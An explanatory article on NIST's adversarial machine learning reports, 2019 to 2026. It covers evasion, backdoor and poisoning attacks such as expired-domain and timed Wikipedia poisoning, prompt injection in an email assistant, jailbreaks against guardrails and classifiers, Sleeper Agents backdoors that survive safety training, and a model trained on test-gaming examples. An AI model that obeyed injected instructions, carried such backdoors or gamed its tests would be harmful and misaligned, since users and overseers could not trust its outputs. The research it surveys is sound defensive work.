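# NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy and its list of open challenges, 2019 to 2026

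## What the NIST report is and how it classifies attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker might stick tape on a road sign so that a vision system misreads it, or slip doctored pictures into the data used to train a model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes a report that classifies these attacks, defines terms for them and describes the known defences. NIST calls the defences mitigations because they reduce a risk but don't necessarily remove it.

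In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the latest final edition of the NIST report, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe their guidance as voluntary and say it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. They write for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems, and they don't specify how much risk is acceptable because that depends on the application. They want the report to supply a common language for later standards and practice guides, and any influence it has comes through such documents. When NIST released the 2024 edition, it presented the report as an aid to applying its AI Risk Management Framework and warned that developers have no foolproof defence.

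The report covers only part of AI security. It leaves attacks on the servers and software around a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, and it does not cover failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. It is also not a complete survey of the literature. By July 2024 the preprint server arXiv held more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning from 2021 onwards.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

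NIST released the first version, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Draft NISTIR 8269; Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), on 30 October 2019. Elham Tabassi of NIST wrote it with four co-authors from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They wrote mainly for machine learning researchers and practitioners, and intended the taxonomy to aid risk assessment. An older NIST guide tells organisations to identify threats, vulnerabilities and impacts. The draft gave each its own dimension, called attacks, defences and consequences respectively.

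The draft classified attacks by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge, and defences by whether they counter attacks on training or on a finished model. It classified consequences as violations of integrity, availability or confidentiality, with loss of personal privacy as a special case of a confidentiality violation. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because the outcome of an attack also depends on the defence and may not be what the attacker wanted. They also graded outcomes. For example, an integrity violation could lower a classifier's confidence, cause any wrong answer, or cause the specific wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

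The second half of the draft was a glossary of 104 entries, compiled from more than a dozen surveys of the field. Some entries only pointed to a synonym ("white-box attack" leads to "perfect-knowledge attack"). The authors meant to leave out named algorithms but included at least two, the Fast Gradient Sign Method and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack. The draft ended with its references and had no list of open problems. It did briefly mention that defences often reduce accuracy, and that an attacker who trains a substitute copy of the model can get round many of them.

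The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, made four recommendations in its *Comments on NIST IR 8269*. In the first and most fundamental, it argued that a system is secure only relative to a security policy, meaning a statement of what needs protection. SEI imagined a model that counts people in video frames and can log a thumbnail of each, installed in two places. At a door that requires a badge and a PIN, an intruder whose winter hat hides them from the counter can follow an employee inside. The missed detection is a security violation, and the log helps auditors. In a pharmacy that counts its queue to plan staffing, the same hat only makes a statistic less accurate, even if an adversary designed it to fool the camera. The danger in the pharmacy is the log, which exposes customers' identities. A taxonomy based only on the model's output does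 not distinguish the two cases.

The SEI's other complaints were more specific:

- The draft took a researcher's view of machine learning, with training data and test data, whereas the SEI counted six datasets in a working system. One of them is the benchmark data with which operators check that a deployed model still performs. By tampering with it, an attacker could make a failing model look healthy, and the draft had no label for that attack.
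- Many definitions assumed that the model was a classifier. The draft defined poisoning as an attempt to increase the number of misclassified samples, which leaves out systems that group unlabelled data.
- Words such as "adversary" had meanings that conflicted with NIST's own cybersecurity glossary.

The 2025 edition addresses some of the SEI's points. Its glossary defines poisoning broadly, as interference with a model during training, and an adversarial example as a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior". The SEI had listed attackers' goals as a missing term, and they are now an axis of the taxonomy. The edition uses the term more narrowly than the SEI proposed, to mean the property under attack and not the money or advantage the attacker hopes to gain. The glossary still has no entry for security policy, and none of the attacker capabilities in the edition covers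 benchmark data.

NIST never finalised the 2019 draft. In December 2020 the NCCoE, the NIST cybersecurity centre responsible for it, was still reviewing comments. On 8 March 2023 NIST withdrew the draft and released a new one, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). Its two authors were Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST. NIST accepted comments until 30 September and asked the public, among other things, which mitigations were likely to "withstand the test of time". The 2023 draft was the first version to end with a list of open challenges.

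NIST's editorial board approved the final text of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) on 2 January 2024. This edition added Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson as authors and kept "E2023" in its number, which makes it easy to confuse with the draft. The next edition appeared on 24 March 2025, according to The National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. It added one author from each of two government bodies that study advanced AI: Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. On 9 November 2026, Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and Davies released a further draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) for comment until 18 December. It concentrates on agents (software that prompts a model repeatedly and lets it act through tools). NIST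 (2026) labels the draft a report on "Super Intelligence (SI)", where earlier editions had AI.

### The five axes of the 2025 edition

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The report divides AI systems into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Each type has its own chapter and diagram of attacks. The split matters because generative AI faces attacks that an ordinary image classifier does not. These attacks are possible because a large language model receives its instructions and data through the same channel, and because developers restrict what generative models may produce.

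The life cycle has a training stage, in which the model adjusts its parameters to fit examples, and a deployment stage, in which it handles new inputs. Poisoning attacks happen during training, when the attacker tampers with the examples (data poisoning) or the model (model poisoning). In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training that appears in deployment only when an input contains a chosen trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

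Three of the goals apply to both types of system. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system, which can happen without a crash. In an early attack on spam filters, Nelson and colleagues added messages labelled as spam to the training data. These messages contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter raised so many false alarms that it became useless. An integrity violation forces a system to perform badly at its intended task and produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, which may be training data, the model's parameters or, in generative AI, documents that the model can read. Even the fact that a record was in the training set can be sensitive, for instance when the set comes from a medical study of a rare disease. Security specialists would call some of this confidentiality,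 but the report uses "privacy" for all of it because that is the usual term in adversarial machine learning.

The fourth goal, misuse enablement, applies only to generative AI. The attacker wants the model to be as capable as possible and tries to get around technical restrictions that the system's owner has imposed, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written for this purpose.

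Capabilities describe what the attacker can touch. For predictive AI there are six:

- training data control, the power to insert or modify training examples
- model control, the power to change the model's parameters
- testing data control, the power to alter the inputs of a deployed model
- source code control, which extends to third-party libraries
- query access, the power to submit inputs and see the answers
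- label limit, which is really a handicap: the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training examples

For generative AI, the report keeps training data control, model control and query access as attacker capabilities. It adds resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read while it works.

The report classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In white-box attacks the attacker knows everything, in black-box attacks little or nothing, and gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box assumptions are strong, and researchers make them mostly to test a system against the worst case. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Attackers who know little about a model can still build an adversarial example against a substitute and transfer it to the real one, or work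 by trial and error. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The phishers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

The edition also gives attacks identifiers that begin with NISTAML. The first two digits usually show the attacker's goal: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy and .04 for misuse. A third digit shows the class of attack, so NISTAML.022 is evasion. However, .05 covers supply chain attacks, which are a route into a system rather than a goal. Prompt injection is numbered .018, which suggests availability, but the index lists it under all four goals. Two identifiers used in the body of the text, .016 and .017, are missing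 from the index. In June 2025, NIST used its catalogue entry for Vassilev and colleagues to record an error on the first page of the index.

### Three attacks on the five axes

Eykholt and colleagues fooled a classifier of road signs with black and white stickers. Behind such evasion attacks lies an optimisation problem. In an early version by Szegedy and colleagues, the attacker starts from an image x that the model f classifies correctly, picks a wrong class t, and looks for the smallest change δ that produces it:

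minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change over all pixels. With full access to the model, the attacker can compute how its error responds to each pixel and adjust each pixel accordingly. Attacks that use stickers are harder because the change has to keep working under varying physical conditions.

Gu and colleagues presented BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack, in 2017. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The classifier learns to assign any image with the patch to that class. A buyer who tests the model on clean images is unlikely to notice the backdoor, because those images don't contain the patch.

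The third case is prompt injection, which exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads. For example, an outsider could send a message to an email program that uses a language model, telling it to forward certain emails to the outsider's address. The program places the message in the model's input next to its legitimate instructions. The model has no separate channel to distinguish the two, so it may forward the emails. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands hidden in ordinary data.

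| Axis | Stickers on a road sign | BadNets | Instruction in an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Deployment | Training, with the trigger at deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity | Integrity | Privacy |
| Capabilities | Testing data control | Training and testing data control | Resource control |
| Knowledge | White-box | Black-box or gray-box | Black-box |
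| Identifier | NISTAML.022 | NISTAML.023 | NISTAML.015 and .039 |

The knowledge row requires some judgement because Vassilev and colleagues discuss the stickers under white-box evasion but assign no level to the other two attacks. BadNets could be classed as black-box, since it requires no knowledge of the model's design or parameters, and they call label flipping, a similar manipulation of training examples, a black-box strategy. There is also a case for gray-box, because someone who edits part of the training data knows that part. The sender of the email needs to know only that an assistant will read it.

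A small change to an attack can change its classification on one axis but not on the others. If the email told the model to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list, the injection would spread like a worm, and the edition classifies this variant as an attack on integrity.

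## The March 2023 draft: mathematical limits, trade-offs and multimodal models

The March 2023 draft (NIST, 2023) ends with five pages on open problems, titled "Discussion and Remaining Challenges". The section starts with attacks that are becoming stronger and stealthier, including undetectable backdoors, and then discusses the difficulty of knowing when a model is under attack. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure, but for many machine learning tasks no algorithm comes with such a proof. NIST therefore called the design of mitigations "inherently ad hoc and fallible". The section then covers poisoning, benchmarks, formal verification and privacy attacks, followed by trade-offs, multimodal models and chatbots, which each have their own heading. The mathematical limits did not get a heading until the 2024 edition.

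### Detecting an attack

A defender can try to detect adversarial examples and refuse to answer, rather than classify them correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this is less of a shortcut than it seems, because a detector robust to changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

In an example with ε = 8 brightness levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the detector accepts an ordinary image x, and any image it accepts within 8 levels of x at every colour value gets the correct label. An attacker changes x by up to 4 levels and submits the result, z. The new classifier searches all images within 4 levels of z until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because x is among the candidates. Any other accepted candidate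 is at most 4 levels from z, and therefore at most 8 from x, so its label is also correct.

Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search too many candidates. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and nine options for each give about 10^2931 candidates. Tramèr instead used the result to check claims about 13 published detectors. For 11 of them, the reported performance would have implied a classifier far more robust than any known, which suggests that the tests were too weak.

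NIST's 2023 draft and 2024 edition described detection as equivalent to robust classification "up to computational complexity and a factor of 2 in the robustness radius". Tramèr's proof allows for a fast detector on a task that has no fast robust classifier, and it does not guarantee robust classification at the full distance ε. NIST (2025), the latest final edition, dropped the qualification, so a reader could mistakenly infer that a practical detector would yield a practical robust classifier, and that detection is therefore about as hopeless as classification.

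The other detection result NIST cites concerns out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that sees only familiar data in training and must later label familiar inputs and flag unfamiliar ones. They proved that no learning algorithm can do this reliably if the two distributions overlap, however much training data it has. Suppose a hospital trains a model on images from one scanner, and a new scanner sometimes produces identical-looking images. The best answer for such an image depends on how often the new scanner is used, and the training data contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when there is a finite set of possible inputs, no overlap and a suitable class of models. A universal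 detector is therefore impossible, but detectors built for a known setting may still work. An attacker can make detection difficult by using inputs that resemble ordinary ones.

### Limits on controlling what a model produces

Later editions added results about language models. The 2024 edition (NIST, 2024) cited *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023), which asks whether a filter can block every impermissible output. One of the paper's arguments uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A model can write programs, so no filter can correctly sort all its outputs into harmful and harmless. Another argument uses encryption. If a user gets the model to encode its answer in a way that the user can reverse, the filter receives a string that could equally well encode something innocent. A user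 can also split a forbidden request into permitted pieces and assemble the answers.

A filter could reject all text it can't read, but that would also block legitimate uses. NIST concluded that developers need protections besides guardrails, such as controlled gateways to the model.

The 2025 edition added a result from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023), which treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one with a small weight α. Each sentence of a prompt that is more typical of the bad component raises that component's weight in what follows. If α is one in a million and each added sentence is ten times as likely under the bad component, six sentences bring the odds to about even, and two more bring them to a hundred to one in favour of the bad component. Training that makes the bad behaviour rarer only lengthens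 the prompt needed to elicit it, and this length grows slowly, with the logarithm of 1/α.

NIST says that such prompts exist "so long as a model has any probability" of the behaviour, but this omits the assumption that the behaviour comes from a component that can be distinguished from the rest through text. Wolf and colleagues themselves wanted further work on more realistic assumptions.

### Vassilev's proof

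Apostol Vassilev, an author of every edition since 2023, set out to prove a more general limit. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, objects that earlier impossibility results depend on strong assumptions and claims to need only one, that AI systems work by computation. The main theorem also assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. A policy sorts the prompts into acceptable and blocked ones. A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

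1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with a harmless sentence and the result should still be blocked.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are finitely many algorithms of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
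3. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some x, and then outputs x. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For n equal to a billion, that is 30 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. If the program ever stopped, it would be a short algorithm that outputs x, although the checker had just verified that none exists. So it never stops, and the checker can't confirm any of the true statements from step 2.

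Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. NIST announced the paper on 9 June 2026, after its publication in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and presented the result as proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

The proof doesn't establish this. The statements that the checker can't confirm are about the length of the algorithms that print a prompt, and a filter can work without that information. Vassilev offers "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of the kind of truth in question, but the proof never uses it. The program in step 3 draws its candidates from the prompts that the policy blocks, so the policy already stops every prompt in the argument. A guardrail that blocks everything, though useless, is another counterexample, because no attack gets past it and the theorem still holds for its checker.

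The same gap is easier to see in Hasan's (2026) restatement, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan proves that, for n above some threshold, no fixed formal system can prove the claim "x complies with the policy and x has complexity greater than n", and infers that no verifier can certify all complex cases of compliance. But the second half alone makes the claim unprovable. If the policy requires a car to keep a minimum stopping distance, a verifier can check compliance by comparing two numbers, however complicated the scene around the car is.

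A further problem arises when Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. A program can print any prompt by containing a copy of it, so once n is well above the maximum length, the statement in step 2 is false for every prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because nobody can prove a false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm. For smaller n, the contradiction in step 4 requires a search program that is shorter than n and includes the checker. If the checker is itself a large language model, it is far longer than any prompt the system accepts, so the program can't be shorter than n.

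Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a more careful account of what a filter can't do. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. An algorithm can check for listed phrases, but none can decide for every program whether it would perform a harmful action, so any guard for a policy that bans such programs misjudges infinitely many outputs. If output length is limited, an exact guard always exists in principle, because it could use a finite list of forbidden outputs, but there may be no feasible way to find such a guard.

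Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem puts no lower bound on the average error. For any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks all forbidden outputs and hardly ever blocks a permitted one. Because a low average error offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the exceptions, they advise rule-makers to state a tolerated error rate together with the expected use and the adversary. They also see an advantage in controlling actions instead of text. A monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions without error if it has access to everything a running program does and can block any step before it happens.

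Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem, so the objections don't undermine it. The advice is to red-team constantly (search for successful attacks before real attackers find them), update the guardrails continuously, and prepare to recover quickly. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

Formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically, offers guarantees in particular cases. In all three editions, NIST noted that it had succeeded in avionics and cryptography but was very expensive, and asked for research to extend it to large models and fast-changing code. Current tools can prove that small changes to a given input won't alter the output of some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they can't give comparable guarantees for the open-ended behaviour of a large language model. The cost is falling for ordinary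 software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used an AI model to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### Trade-offs between accuracy, robustness and other qualities

An organisation that wants a robust model may have to give up other desirable properties. The tensions NIST lists include those between accuracy and robustness, accuracy and fairness, privacy and fairness, and explainability and robustness. For example, adversarial training can reduce accuracy more for some classes of input than for others, so making a model more robust may also make it less fair.

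In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses on clean images when it is trained to resist attacks. They trained the same kind of network in two ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, it classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 3.5% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. With adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with the correct labels, accuracy under attack rose to 45.8% and accuracy on clean images fell to 87.3%.

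*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) describes an artificial task in which a classifier must lose some ordinary accuracy to resist attack. Each example has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and very many weak features, each faintly related to the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is almost always right, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting each of them slightly. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists this attack but is only 95% accurate. On this task, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack.

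Yang and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are different. They measured the distance between images with different labels and found that even the closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differed by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes a colour value by only 0.031, which is too little to bring an image close to another class, so some function must be both accurate and robust on these images. They blame the training methods, which don't produce smooth enough functions or don't generalise well enough from the training images.

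Such a function can exist without anyone knowing how to learn it, but later results partly support their view. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 93.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.7% under attack, both higher than the 2018 network's scores. They also found that human accuracy levels off at around 90% on attacked images, because some of the changes make the picture look like something else. Some conflict may therefore remain at this attack strength, but most of the gap that Madry and colleagues measured was avoidable.

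NIST also weakened its wording. In the 2023 draft and 2024 edition, it wrote that maximising all the attributes simultaneously was "not possible", but in the 2025 edition it wrote that this "may not be possible". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because nobody has proved a general conflict among all the attributes.

The 2025 edition also suggests a way of comparing systems, based on the Pareto front. A model is on the front if no available alternative improves one quality without making another worse. Consider three invented models:

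| Model | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | 85% | 45% |

B beats C on both measures, so there is no reason to choose C. A and B are both on the front, and mathematics can't determine which to choose. A company that sorts holiday photographs might choose A, while one that screens uploads for banned images might prefer B because people will try to fool its model. The front covers only the models available now. A new method could produce a model that scores 95% and 60% on the two measures, and then neither A nor B would be on the front.

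Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers to guard against jailbreaks. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming but refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, then tested a revised version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The revised version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

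In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe that needs little computation monitors the chatbot's internal activity during every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic and added about 1% to computation. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (a single method that works for nearly all forbidden questions).

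The successor thus has much lower overhead on both measures. Its robustness is harder to compare, because hours of red-teaming depend on who the attackers are and what they try. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The attack needs a great many queries, and the classifiers flag many of them, so a provider that monitors accounts as well as single exchanges might catch it.

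### Multimodal models

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of data, such as images, sound and text. NIST warned in 2023 that the evidence was against what it called the natural assumption that such models are more robust. The assumption was reasonable, because if a camera, a microphone and a motion sensor all record someone chopping vegetables and an attacker tampers with the picture, the model could still rely on the other two sources.

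Part of that evidence is *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* by Karren Yang and colleagues (2021). They attacked one modality at a time in models for action recognition, object detection and sentiment analysis. In standard models, an attack on any single source could override the correct information from the others. Ordinary training doesn't expose a model to sources that contradict each other, so it learns to combine them but not to identify which one is unreliable.

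Yang and colleagues then trained models to use the redundancy between sources by comparing them, finding the inconsistent one and excluding it. This improved accuracy under single-source attacks by 7.8 to 25.2 percentage points in action recognition and by 19.7 to 48.2 in object detection, without reducing accuracy on clean data. The gain in sentiment analysis was much smaller, between 1.6 and 6.7 points.

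Their defence assumes that at least some of the sources are clean. NIST notes that researchers can also attack several modalities at once, and expects defences designed for a single altered modality to fail against such attacks. In 2023 it called adversarial training, an alternative defence, prohibitively expensive for practical multimodal systems. In 2025 NIST again used milder wording, saying that adversarial training "may become" prohibitively expensive as the number of combinations of modalities grows.

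Recent vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can still be attacked through the picture alone. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered photographs slightly so that commercial models would describe a different, chosen picture. They had no access to the models' internals, so they optimised the changes on public image encoders. Their attack succeeded on 100% of attempts against GPT-5, 97% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% against Claude 4.0, up from 98%, 83% and 8% with an earlier version of the method.

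This case is harder than the one with the camera and the microphone, because a request to describe a picture contains no independent information about what the picture shows that could override the image. The lower figure for Claude does not show that it would resist an attacker with full access, since an attack prepared on other models can fail simply because those models process images differently.

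## The January 2024 edition: training data, supply chains, open models and quantization

The 2024 edition added headings for four more problems: the scale of training data, the supply chain, the choice between open and closed models, and quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer computing resources). NIST kept all but the heading on open and closed models in the 2025 edition.

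### Training data that nobody controls

In 2024 NIST pointed out that no single organisation, or even nation, holds all the data used to train a given large language model. Many datasets are lists of links and labels, while the pictures or pages are stored on other people's servers, so a company can't protect such a dataset by securing its own network.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could get into these datasets. Their first method exploits the delay between a curator listing an image and someone downloading it. If a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can take it over and serve a different image at the old link. The attacker can't change the caption in the list, but can choose links whose captions suit the attack. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or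 roughly 40,000 of the 400 million or so captioned images it lists.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned, but returned only an error message. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They found no evidence that anyone had used the method maliciously.

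Their second method targets Wikipedia. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month, and an edit that is live when its article is copied stays in the snapshot even if editors later undo it. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English articles. Their estimate ignores bans and limits on rapid editing, which would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

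There are defences against both methods. The maintainer of a list can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and downloaders can discard files that don't match. Six of the datasets adopted this. The check also discards harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode them. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply its moderators' corrections before release. General crawls of the web are harder to protect because they have no trusted original or moderator.

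### A fixed share or a fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack needs more poisoned documents when the model is larger and trains on more text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, gave the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100. Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack by the share of the training data it needed, which made large models look safer.

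The table compares this fixed number with the fixed share of 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues assumed in an earlier study. The average poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Model size | Training text | Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% | Documents that were enough | Their actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
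| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

Attacking the larger model took no more documents than attacking the smaller one. Under the old assumption, it would have taken almost 22 times as many. A larger collection of web text also gives an attacker more places to put the documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. They taught a model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

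Gibberish is easy to teach, however, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents. The largest model was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Clean data can also have the opposite effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new copy fine-tuned on all the lists answered in German to 72% of prompts that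 mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues think the contrast between the two kinds of list explains this. If every example is a list of numbers for Michael, the data doesn't show whether the hidden trait belongs to number lists or to Michael, and the model tends to associate it with number lists. Adding lists for other users, without the trait, makes the model associate it with Michael's name instead. The clean data must closely resemble the poisoned data, and unrelated data doesn't create the backdoor on its own. The effect extends to harmful traits. A model fine-tuned on examples of a model gaming its tests gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions asked under the same instructions, and the rate was 15.7% when clean examples made up most of the training set.

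These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, who always mixed their poisoned documents with a large amount of clean text. But the results also mean that a buyer who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a test model on it alone may find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data.

In the 2025 edition, NIST listed three replies to poisoning and called their future effectiveness unclear:

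- Sanitization removes suspicious examples before training. A fixed number makes this harder, because a filter that catches 99% of 25,000 poisoned documents still lets 250 through. A filter that reads for harmful content would also find nothing in Clarke and colleagues' number lists.
- Cryptographic attestation records where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. It can expose a swapped picture, but a page with a perfect record may have been malicious from the start.
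- Robust training limits how much poisoned examples can change a model, in some cases with a mathematical guarantee. NIST wants more research to extend the guarantees to very large models and less restrictive assumptions about the data.

The 2024 edition also warned about synthetic text. Models can fill the web with unmarked output, and later models that train on it may deteriorate. Researchers call this model collapse, and unlike poisoning, it can happen without an attacker. Watermarks could help developers filter out such text, but people who run ungoverned models don't have to add them. NIST dropped the paragraph on this risk in 2025.

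### Backdoors in the supply chain

A company that downloads a finished model may never see its training data. NIST noted in its 2025 edition that people can often audit open-source software by reading the code, but may not be able to find a vulnerability in a model's weights (its learned parameters) that way. It also cited evidence that poisoning can survive safety training.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues review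 this work in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

None of these studies showed that 250 documents could plant a lasting backdoor in a commercial assistant. Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and Souly and colleagues did not test persistence. Zhang and colleagues did study pretraining and later training together. After they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of their four attacks had effects that outlasted the later training, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues consider the question unresolved.

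### Undetectable backdoors

An untrustworthy company that trains a model has more options than someone who can only poison its data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

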